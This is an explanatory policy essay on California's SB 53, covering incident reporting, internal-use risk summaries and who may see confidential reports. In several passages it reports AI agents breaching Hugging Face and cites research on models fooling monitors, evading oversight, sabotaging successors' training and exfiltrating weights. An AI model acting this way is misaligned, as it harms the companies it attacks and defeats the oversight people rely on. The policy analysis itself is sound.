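A company's own safety framework could fill part of this gap. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they have written. If a company commits in its framework to preserving logs and finding the cause of every incident, failing to do so is a violation. A company that makes a vaguer commitment takes on less legal risk.

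Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to report. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the act applies to, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The act does not specify whether a report filed a month late counts as one violation or several.

The business groups thought the same penalty was too harsh. In their letter, they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation. The final act has no such grace period, though a court could set a small penalty for a small mistake.

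The size of the fine matters less if nobody finds out about the incident. The Attorney General cannot sue over a missing report without learning that a reportable incident occurred. If the company doesn't file, the state would have to hear about it from a victim, a journalist or an employee, such as one of the safety staff whom the whistleblower chapter protects.

### Reporting to the federal government instead

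SB 53 also allows for an arrangement in which a developer would comply without sending California any incident reports. It would work as follows:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
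2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard.
3. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with its incident reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53.

The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. The developer would still have to send internal-use summaries to Cal OES, because a different section of the act requires them.

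Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal document so far, and it had little to consider until October 2026. That month, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents.

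The voluntary practices are the closest to a candidate for Cal OES to designate. Being voluntary does not rule them out, because SB 53 accepts guidance documents that only state standards. If Cal OES designated them, they would become binding on any developer that chose this route.

The practices Hoefer describes are much broader than SB 53 in one respect, because a "control incident" does not have to hurt anyone or involve deception by the agent. They define it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have counted. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis and a report after the event, which would answer many of Arnold and Llerena's questions.

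But they are narrower in other ways. They concern training and evaluation, whereas SB 53 also covers models the public is using. Their definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker's instructions are the main cause of the agent's actions. Cal OES could reasonably conclude that they do not match California's rules closely enough.

Designating a federal standard could therefore produce better reports but leave California with fewer of them. Cal OES would know which companies had chosen to follow the federal standard, but it would not automatically learn about their incidents. The Attorney General could still sue a company that failed to follow the standard, but violations would be harder to spot because the reports would go to the federal government.

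Congress could also override California's rules directly, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, describes a proposal that combines incident reporting with limits on state law.

### Use of the system so far

Cal OES has not published a count of the incident reports it has received. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report on critical safety incidents. As of August 2026, the entry showed no filing.

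Pho's account of the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach gives no figure either. Bauer-Kahan said at that hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which suggests that the legislators closest to the law were unsure how companies were using it.

Her remark was about the whole act, and outsiders can check compliance with some of its other duties. In September, for example, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this allegation because anyone can look for a public document and notice that it is missing, whereas only the company and the state can check for a missing incident report.

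Cal OES has few resources for this work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (March 2026) lists the Governor's proposal to give the office two positions and $618,000 a year to carry out SB 53, starting in the 2026–27 budget year. The whole office's proposed budget was $3 billion, with 1,914 positions.

The $618,000 proposed for SB 53 was also well below an earlier estimate. In September 2025, the California Legislature's floor analysis put the cost to Cal OES at possibly "the low millions of dollars annually", depending on staffing. This covered receiving the internal-use summaries, reviewing incident reports, writing the annual report and adopting any regulations. The budget agenda describes the $618,000 as money to set up the two reporting mechanisms. Committee staff recommended leaving the proposal open for a later decision.

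Two people may be enough if only a handful of companies file and each report is a few sentences long. They would have a harder time judging a company's technical explanation of a serious incident, particularly if several companies reported at once. The Governor proposed more for the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. It would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for its work on SB 53.

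Cal OES has at least recruited Michael Chen, who, while at the University of Oxford, worked on the Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53. In that study, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about AI incidents. The office's workload could also grow. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced that the state's Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, had recommended expanding incident reporting.

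## Summaries of risk from models used inside the company

Under section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, even if no incident has occurred. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives to Cal OES in writing. Companies send these summaries through the Cal OES portal. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send them.

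The state could learn from these summaries about risks that never lead to a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena give the examples of surprising developments in AI research and deceptive model behavior that does not meet the definition of an incident. If OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach as an incident, the state was most likely to read the company's assessment of the breach in OpenAI's next internal-use summary.

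### Why internal models matter

Developers usually use their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies and regulators, give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch.

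The internal period seems to have shortened since GPT-4, though companies often don't disclose its length. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models could widen again as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. A company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason not to share it with competitors. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

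Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product, partly to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. An employee with access to such a version could misuse it in ways a customer could not.

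A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer may have access to the systems that train and test its successors. Delaney and colleagues warn that such a model, or a malicious employee, could corrupt the next model's training data, undermine safety research or copy the weights out of the company. Such sabotage could build up over several generations of models and be hard to detect.

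The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a similar reason for requiring the summaries. It wrote in September 2025 that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

### What a summary has to contain

SB 53 lists four pieces of information for an incident report but none for an internal-use summary. The Cal OES page for filers adds no instructions about what to include. A company that had written a 100-page assessment could apparently send only the sentence "We assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from internal use of our frontier models and concluded that it was low." If that was an honest account of the assessment, the company does not seem to have broken any rule.

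The rule against materially false or misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk, including these summaries. It would be difficult to enforce here because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the state receives summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and SB 53 has no mechanism for independent verification.

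Charnock and colleagues listed what a useful disclosure would include. For example, they ask how long models usually work without a human steering them, and what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. Other questions concern safeguards, such as whether the company has tested if the model can be made to fool the company's monitors consistently. The answers would help an official judge whether a conclusion of "low risk" was reasonable.

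The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than SB 53 on this point. Companies that sign it must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company that has signed may therefore already have written a description that California does not require.

#### The meaning of "internal use"

SB 53 does not define "internal use", and researchers differ on which models it covers. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the developer's organization, so a model stops counting once customers can use it. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as training or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. Delaney and colleagues count unreleased models, as well as released ones that the company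 runs internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, would count as an internal model under Delaney and colleagues' definition but not under Kwon and Casper's. The model was already public, but OpenAI was running it with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

A company could also argue that testing a model is not using it. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model separately, and an evaluation arguably belongs under development. On that reading, a company could leave the risks of its own tests out of the summaries, including tests like the one that led to the breach. The Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally weighs against this narrow reading, but nobody has settled the question. The California Department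 of Technology has invited public comment on the three definitions it reviews each year, but "internal use" is not one of them because the act never defines it.

#### Models that arrive between summaries

A model's entire period of internal use can fall between two quarterly summaries. If a company filed summaries on 20 February and 20 May, it could start using a model internally on 24 February and announce it on 7 April, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Cal OES would then first learn about the model from news of the announcement.

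The act mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but the phrase could refer to updates to the schedule or to the summaries. Even if it refers to the summaries, the law does not define which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reporting dates, as Kwon and Casper observe. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

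### Does the law discourage companies from assessing risk?

A company has something to summarize only if it has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, when a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum requirements for it. A careful assessment may reveal something alarming that the company then has to report to the state. If a company makes no assessment, SB 53 does not even require it to tell Cal OES so.

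The best reply to this objection is that another part of SB 53 pushes companies to make assessments. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law lets a company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow what it has set out.

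A company that promised an assessment every three months and then skipped one would violate SB 53. It could change its framework to promise less, but it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so outsiders would at least see that the promise had become weaker.

This works only if the company promised something definite, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan. OpenAI promises little about internal use in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European code. The framework applies OpenAI's risk assessment process to models available outside the company, but to internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, while its firmest commitments to testing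 concern the period before deployment. The Attorney General would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken this framework by failing to assess a particular internal model.

OpenAI's wording also looks narrower than the law's. SB 53 covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, and a model circumventing oversight is only one example. An employee who used an internal model to design a biological weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the model never evaded oversight. The security section of OpenAI's framework lists measures against insider threats, such as screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity, but that is different from assessing what a malicious employee could do with a particular model.

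Confidentiality somewhat reduces the incentive problem, because a company has less to fear from a candid assessment if only a few officials will read the summary. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these assessments, giving them a stronger reason to avoid writing down bad news. But publication would also have let anyone notice that a company had produced no assessment. Under the final law, only Cal OES can notice this, and it may not know whether the company has broken a promise or had nothing to summarize.

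Arnold and Llerena's objection is therefore strongest for companies with vague frameworks, and the law puts the most pressure on companies that were already willing to commit themselves.

### Why the summaries are harder to see than incident reports

According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July draft would have let companies redact the assessments they published, as long as they described what they removed and why. The final law replaced the published assessment with a confidential summary, which has more protection than an incident report.

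Some of that protection is express, and some depends on what the California Legislature left out.

| Route to the information | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Basis for the treatment of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under the Public Records Act | Exempt | Exempt | Express |
| Access by state personnel | No general need-to-know rule | Only those with a specific need to know | Express |
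| Transmission to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies | Allowed | Not mentioned | Inference from silence |
| Cal OES's annual report | Anonymized and aggregated information | Not mentioned | Inference from silence |

The need-to-know rule is the clearest difference. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel who need to know the information and to protect the documents from unauthorized access. The act does not specify whether "personnel" means only Cal OES's own staff or could perhaps include a lawyer at the Department of Justice. This matters because only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to send a summary, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express right to read one.

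The rule also covers "any reports related to internal use", a broader category than the summaries. If a company marks an incident as associated with internal use, the need-to-know rule may apply to that report, even though the act expressly allows Cal OES to send incident reports to other officials.

The clause on transmission lists incident reports and employee reports, but not internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the next clause, on the Public Records Act, lists all three. A court could reasonably conclude that Cal OES is not allowed to pass the summaries on.

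SB 53 does not expressly forbid sharing a summary with the governor, and one could argue that a governor facing an emergency has a specific need to know what it contains. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing information about internal use, because that information may be the most relevant to national security and states often lack the expertise to act on it alone.

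The conclusion that the annual report leaves out the summaries is also an inference, though a strong one. The act defines that report as information about "critical safety incidents that have been reviewed" by Cal OES. It neither prohibits the office from separately announcing how many companies sent summaries nor requires it to. The committee's September analysis described the annual report and the power to share incident reports, then added that assessments of internal-use risk were "still shielded from public disclosure". That supports reading the omission as intentional, at least as far as the public is concerned.

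The Legislature gave the same reason for keeping both kinds of document secret and did not explain why the summaries need extra protection. One possible reason is that the summaries might describe a company's defenses in detail. Delaney and colleagues note that describing how a company guards against malicious insiders could help such an insider. They consider information about misbehavior by the models themselves more suitable for a public summary, but SB 53 does not distinguish between the two kinds of information.

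### What companies publish themselves

OpenAI's framework does not mention the summaries, and Anthropic's post announcing its SB 53 framework gives no schedule for sending them. The law requires a company to give its schedule only to Cal OES, whereas the July draft would have required the company to state it, in days, in its published safety protocol. An outsider therefore has no reliable way to know whether a summary is late.

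Companies publish other information about internal use, and Anthropic has published the most. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 is more than 100 pages long and evaluates how much catastrophic risk the company's AI systems pose. The report covers several ways the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated checks on the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and on proposed changes to its code. Anthropic redacted one appendix entirely.

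Outsiders have also tested some of Anthropic's claims. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR internal materials and answered its questions. Charnock and colleagues also describe a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 requires no comparable check on a confidential summary. A researcher could well learn more from Anthropic's public documents than from a summary that met only the legal minimum.

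The weakness of these documents is that the company can stop producing them. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary and keeps separate from its SB 53 framework. Unless Anthropic also commits to the reports in that framework, it could probably stop publishing them without breaking the law. The rule against false statements applies to any reports it does publish.

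OpenAI makes a similar division. It calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, and uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for its regulatory obligations. According to Delaney and colleagues, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes safeguards for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Both companies' frameworks are useful for learning what they plan to do, but they are poor substitutes for a summary of an assessment because a plan does not include what the company found when it examined a particular model.

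System cards come closer to reporting findings. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is the source for the date internal use began and the existence of the helpful-only versions. But Anthropic published it in April, after using the model internally for six weeks. Researchers can use such a card to reconstruct what happened, but not to follow the risk at the time.

A company that publishes a detailed account of its monitoring may also look riskier than one that publishes only a general policy, because it has disclosed more. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format partly so that readers can compare companies. Charnock and colleagues think most of the information could appear publicly in summarized or redacted form, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. They acknowledge that some disclosures could do harm. For example, if a company revealed that it had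 shifted much of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up their own research. SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing an internal-use summary with such details removed.

Public documents are least likely to help with models that a company never releases. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and the public learned of its role only after the model had attacked another company.

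## Who may see the reports

When a company reports an incident to the state but publishes nothing about it, an outside researcher has to get the details from an official. The obvious way is to file a records request with Cal OES. The researcher could also look for a copy that Cal OES has sent to someone else, or take a job that involves reading the reports.

### Requesting a report

People who request records under the Public Records Act do not have to give a reason. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes the California courts as calling access to government records "a fundamental interest of citizenship". An agency can refuse a request only if a statute specifically exempts the record or the need for confidentiality clearly outweighs the public's right to access, according to the City of Seal Beach's handbook on the act.

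SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from the California Public Records Act (Business and Professions Code section 22757.13(f)). Cal OES can withhold a report without weighing the public interest in it or showing that its release would harm anyone. The exemption has no end date, so the office could refuse a request in 2046 for a report filed in 2026.

The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify a limit like this when it passes one. In its finding, the Legislature warned that publishing some details from these documents "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Both dangers usually fade, because the response ends and the company can fix the flaw that caused the incident, but the report stays exempt. The finding does not mention trade secrets or the need for companies to be candid, which are common arguments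 for this kind of secrecy.

#### Does the exemption forbid release?

An exemption from the Public Records Act normally allows an agency to refuse a request but does not stop it from releasing the record if it wants to. A state appeal court took this view in *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974), a case about consumer complaints against collection agencies. Section 7921.500 of the Government Code now makes a similar statement about the act's own exemptions, unless another law prohibits disclosure. (The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021) reorganized the act, so older cases and guides use different section numbers.)

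SB 53 fits this pattern because it describes incident reports as exempt but does not order Cal OES to keep them secret. The Legislature used much stricter language for internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The exemption alone therefore probably does not prevent Cal OES from publishing an incident report. It is harder to tell whether the act's list of permitted recipients does.

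A company that wrote a detailed report could also reasonably complain if Cal OES published it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that leads to the filing portal, says developers and the public can "confidentially submit" incident reports as well as internal-use summaries, though SB 53 itself uses that word only for the summaries. The company could also sue to stop the release. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeal court recognized that someone affected by a release can do this, but only if a law makes the record confidential. The company would have to identify such a law, perhaps one protecting trade secrets.

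#### Losing the exemption

Cal OES cannot easily show a report to one trusted researcher and refuse everyone else. Under California Government Code section 7921.505, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally gives up its right to withhold that record. The court applied the same principle in *Kehoe*, where a state bureau had shown complaints to the collection agencies they were about. It ruled that the bureau could not then withhold the complaints from the public.

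So if Cal OES gave a report to a Stanford laboratory as a favor, a journalist or a rival AI company could demand a copy. The rule protects the public from official favoritism, but it discourages the limited sharing that might be easiest for researchers to get.

Under the section's exceptions, an agency keeps the exemption when it discloses a record in a legal proceeding, when a law requires the disclosure, or when it shares the record with a governmental agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. In the last case, the head of the receiving agency must authorize in writing each person who may see the record. Accidental disclosure usually does not waive the exemption either. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a city had not lost the protection for privileged documents by releasing them accidentally.

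#### Challenging a refusal

A requester can challenge a refusal in superior court. The judge may examine the record in private. If the requester wins, the agency must pay the requester's legal costs and attorney's fees.

The exemption plainly covers incident reports, so a requester has little room to argue for their release. A requester has a better chance with records that merely relate to a report. California's constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, and the exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", not every document Cal OES writes or receives about AI.

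### What a researcher can still request

Cal OES's count of the reports it has received, its procedures for handling them, its contracts and its budget papers are not themselves reports. Some of these records should exist by now. At the August 2026 hearing on AI and cybersecurity, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the office was writing standard operating procedures to set out the state's options and bring in the right agencies when a company reports an extreme incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

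Snow's testimony also suggests that Cal OES may have more interesting records from its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the portal, Snow gave no number. He said Cal OES was working with both companies on their recent incidents and on sharing information, and that the OpenAI breach had not met SB 53's reporting threshold.

If Snow is right about the threshold, anything OpenAI has sent Cal OES about the breach is not obviously a report of a critical safety incident, so the SB 53 exemption may not cover it. Cal OES could argue that the exemption protects any report a company files under the act, even if the event turns out not to qualify. That argument would be harder to make for emails that nobody intended as an SB 53 report.

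A researcher could send Cal OES a request like this:

> Under the California Public Records Act (Government Code section 7920.000 and following), I request copies of the following records from 1 January 2026 to the date of this request:
>
> 1. Records showing how many critical safety incident reports Cal OES has received under Business and Professions Code section 22757.13, by month, with separate figures for developers and members of the public.
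> 2. A blank copy of the reporting form and any instructions for filling it in.
> 3. Procedures for reviewing incident reports and for deciding whether to send them to other officials.
> 4. Logs or cover letters showing the date and recipient of any incident report sent under section 22757.13(e). You may remove the contents of the report and the name of the developer.
> 5. Contracts and budget documents for the reporting portal and for the review of reports.
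> 6. Correspondence with OpenAI about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, excluding any report filed under section 22757.13.
>
> If part of a record is exempt, please release the rest and identify the exemption for each part you withhold. If you have no records for an item, please tell me.

The request is for records because the act does not require an agency to answer questions or write a new document. An agency may have to extract figures from a database, but it can charge for the work.

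| Item | Likely grounds for refusal | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts | A small number might help people guess which company reported | Good |
| 2. Blank form | None that is obvious, since anyone can open the portal | Very good |
| 3. Procedures | They are drafts, or they reveal security procedures | Mixed |
| 4. Records of transfers | They reveal that an incident occurred, or disclosure would harm cooperation with other agencies | Uncertain |
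| 5. Contracts and budget papers | They contain a supplier's trade secrets or details of the portal's security | Good, with redactions |
| 6. Correspondence with OpenAI | SB 53's exemption, intelligence information, trade secrets, or a public interest in confidentiality | Uncertain |

Cal OES has an unusually useful ground for refusing items 3 and 6. Section 7923.600 of the Government Code, best known for protecting police files, also explicitly protects Cal OES's intelligence information and security procedures. Cal OES could argue that its plan for responding to a rogue AI model is a security procedure, and that a company's account of how its agents broke into another business is intelligence. Either argument would be harder to make for an ordinary checklist for deciding which reports go to the Governor.

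Item 1 is modest but worth asking for, because even a count of zero would be useful to a researcher. AI companies publicly disclosed several serious incidents over the summer, so a count of zero would mean that no company had considered any of them reportable, or that none had complied with the law.

Cal OES must decide within 10 days whether it has records it can disclose, and must give its reasons and estimate when it will provide the records, as *AB 370* (2025), a note to public agencies from the law firm LCW, explains. The records can arrive after the 10-day deadline. The agency can extend the deadline for its decision in unusual circumstances, which under a recent amendment can include a cyberattack.

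### Sending reports to other officials

SB 53 allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security.

SB 53 allows officials to share the reports with legislators and the governor but does not require them to. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a guide to the act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes the clause as an authorization. CalMatters, however, reported in December 2025 that the reports would be shared with legislators and Governor Newsom. Legislators have no right under SB 53 to demand a report, though a committee could try to subpoena one under its general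 powers.

The duty to consider risks is also fairly loose, because an official who has considered a company's trade secrets can still send the full report. SB 53 does not require officials to redact it, tell the company or announce the transfer. The law has no rule for what happens if the Attorney General wants to send a report and Cal OES objects. The Attorney General may also need to get the report from Cal OES first, since companies file with Cal OES.

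#### Is the list complete?

The four recipients do not include researchers, other companies, foreign governments or international bodies. The act does not expressly prohibit officials from sending them reports, so a researcher might argue that Cal OES is free to do so.

This argument has some merit. The exemption only removes the reports from the Public Records Act. The clause on transfers would have a purpose even if the list were incomplete, because it gives the Attorney General a role, covers employee reports as well as incident reports, and requires officials to consider the risks. The Legislature used the word "only" to restrict access to internal-use summaries, but did not use it here.

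But courts often read a list of permitted recipients as excluding everyone else. If Cal OES could already send a report to any professor, it would be odd for the Legislature to give it special permission to send one to the Governor. The question is close, and a cautious agency will probably treat the list as complete.

Researchers at a public university such as Berkeley might also argue that they are part of an "appropriate state agency", because the University of California is subject to the Public Records Act much like other state bodies. But another part of SB 53, on a planned public computing cluster, groups the university with "other public and private academic research institutions". This suggests that the Legislature thought of the university as a research institution rather than an agency that responds to incidents.

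Foreign governments have a better chance of receiving information indirectly. California could send a report to a federal agency, which could then share it with an ally. Arnold and Llerena think the United States and its close allies should exchange selected information about AI security incidents, and they describe Britain's AI Security Institute as a source of trusted expertise. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act allows European authorities to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. None of this would help much with an international assessment, which needs evidence that can be cited.

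#### Does a copy stay secret?

A copy held by the Governor or another state agency probably remains exempt. The exemption applies to a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", and sending a copy elsewhere doesn't change where the report was submitted.

The Legislature has its own records law, the Legislative Open Records Act, which lets it withhold correspondence with individual members and records that other state laws exempt from disclosure. A researcher who asked a committee for a report would therefore probably get the same answer as from Cal OES.

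A legislator could still reveal what a report contained. SB 53 does not require recipients to keep reports secret and sets no penalty for disclosing one. For example, a committee chair who had read about a loss-of-control incident could describe it at a public hearing. Researchers might learn about some incidents this way, but the possibility of disclosure also gives Cal OES a reason not to send the report.

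California's exemption does not bind a federal agency. A researcher could request the agency's copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but that law has its own exemptions, including one for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a business normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. A company could point to the word "confidentially" on the Cal OES website as its assurance. The federal agency could also withhold classified material and some law enforcement records.

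A federal agency would struggle to justify withholding the date of an incident as confidential commercial information, but it could easily justify withholding a description of the company's monitoring system. The larger difficulty is finding out whether the agency has a copy of the report, so a researcher should first ask Cal OES for its records of transfers.

### Reading the reports as an insider

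A researcher who works for Cal OES could read the reports as part of the job. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, now works for the office, but it is not clear from his public affiliation whether his role includes access to the reports.

Cal OES could also hire an outside expert as a contractor. The waiver rule supports this because its definition of an agency includes an "agent" acting within the scope of that role, so showing a report to a contractor who is helping to review it should not make the report public. SB 53 has no need-to-know rule for most incident reports, so a contractor could see them more easily than the internal-use summaries.

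Cal OES has practical reasons to use contractors. Many incident reports will be about technical failures that few people outside the AI companies understand, and the Governor proposed only two positions at Cal OES for SB 53. An independent evaluator could help the office decide what to ask a company next. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to need some help from third-party auditors.

Companies would have reason to worry about where those contractors work next. The Carnegie study's list of contributors gives an idea of how small the field is. Besides Chen's move to Cal OES, Ziosi and colleagues report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and that Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has gone to OpenAI. Someone who reviewed one developer's incidents for the state might later join its competitor, and would still know what they had read even if a contract restricted how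 they could use it.

People with this kind of access may still be unable to use the reports in research. A contractor could learn that three companies had reported the same type of deception but be unable to mention it in a paper, and other researchers could not check the finding. Cal OES might agree to publish a study that left out the confidential details, but the researcher would need to negotiate that before starting work.

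Experts at a federal laboratory might also see the reports. At the August hearing, a cybersecurity expert from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described the laboratory's facilities for testing how AI models perform and how much they could help an attacker. If California sent a report to the Department of Energy, which funds the laboratory, the department might ask the laboratory's experts to examine it. They would have much better equipment than Cal OES for studying the incident, but probably no more freedom to publish.

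### Has California shared a report?

There is no public record of Cal OES or the Attorney General sending an incident report to anyone. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since neither has to announce a transfer.

The August hearing provides slightly better evidence about the Legislature. Bauer-Kahan leads the committee most closely involved with SB 53, and her question to Snow suggests that she had not received a report, though there may have been none to send.

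Snow said Cal OES was working on AI incidents with several organizations, including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SB 53 would allow the office to send reports to these federal agencies. He also named private cybersecurity firms, which are not on the act's list of recipients. He did not say that any of these organizations had received a report, and officials can discuss an attack without sharing the company's report.

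An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED. This differs from the state sharing a report, because OpenAI decided whom to tell and what to tell them. Members of Congress who later asked OpenAI for key records had little success, Mission Local reported in September.

### The case for confidentiality

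People who defend confidential reporting usually argue first that it makes companies more candid. SB 53 requires only four pieces of information about an incident, so a company that explains how its safeguards failed, or admits that it missed earlier warnings, tells the state more than it has to. It is less likely to do this if its competitors and opponents in court can read the report. Arnold and Llerena want much more reporting than SB 53 requires, but they accept that companies need clear confidentiality rules to assure them that their intellectual property will remain private.

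The working group that inspired SB 53 took a similar view of reports to government. Scott Wiener's earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, would also have exempted developers' safety protocols and their auditors' reports from California's Public Records Act. Wiener therefore did not accept secrecy only to get Newsom to sign a weaker law.

Candor matters less to whether a company reports at all, because reporting is mandatory. But the state can't easily detect a missing report, so compliance still depends partly on the company's willingness to come forward.

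Another argument is that a report could help attackers. If it describes a way around one model's safeguards, people may try the same method on other models. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, told legislators that in 2018 attackers took about two months on average to start exploiting a newly discovered software flaw. By 2023, she said, they took about five days, and now they often begin before a fix exists. Publishing a technical report within days of an incident could be dangerous, and 15 days may not be long enough for every affected company to protect itself.

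Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping a whole report confidential. A company may need to describe an unreleased model or its training methods to explain an incident, but officials could remove those passages. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The Legislature could have used the same approach for incident reports, although Cal OES would then have to check each company's proposed redactions.

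### The case for disclosure

Arnold and Llerena argue that a report has little value if it sits in a state agency that cannot do much with it. Companies and the state have already paid most of the cost by then, so they think officials should share the information with people who can use it, mainly in other parts of government. They also want governments to be able to warn the public and companies with vulnerable software.

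Their main evidence for involving the public is what happened after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Academics, policy specialists, skeptics, employees of rival companies and some OpenAI employees examined the published facts and raised many of the questions that investigators needed to answer. Cal OES could not have assembled such a group. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, but if OpenAI had told only the state, most of these people might never have learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

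Voluntary disclosure made that discussion possible, but companies do not offer it consistently. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, belongs to a Stanford group that tracks how transparent AI developers are. CalMatters reported that only three of the 13 companies in the group's 2025 study regularly produced incident reports, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year. After the breach, KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models had escaped at companies that kept quiet about it.

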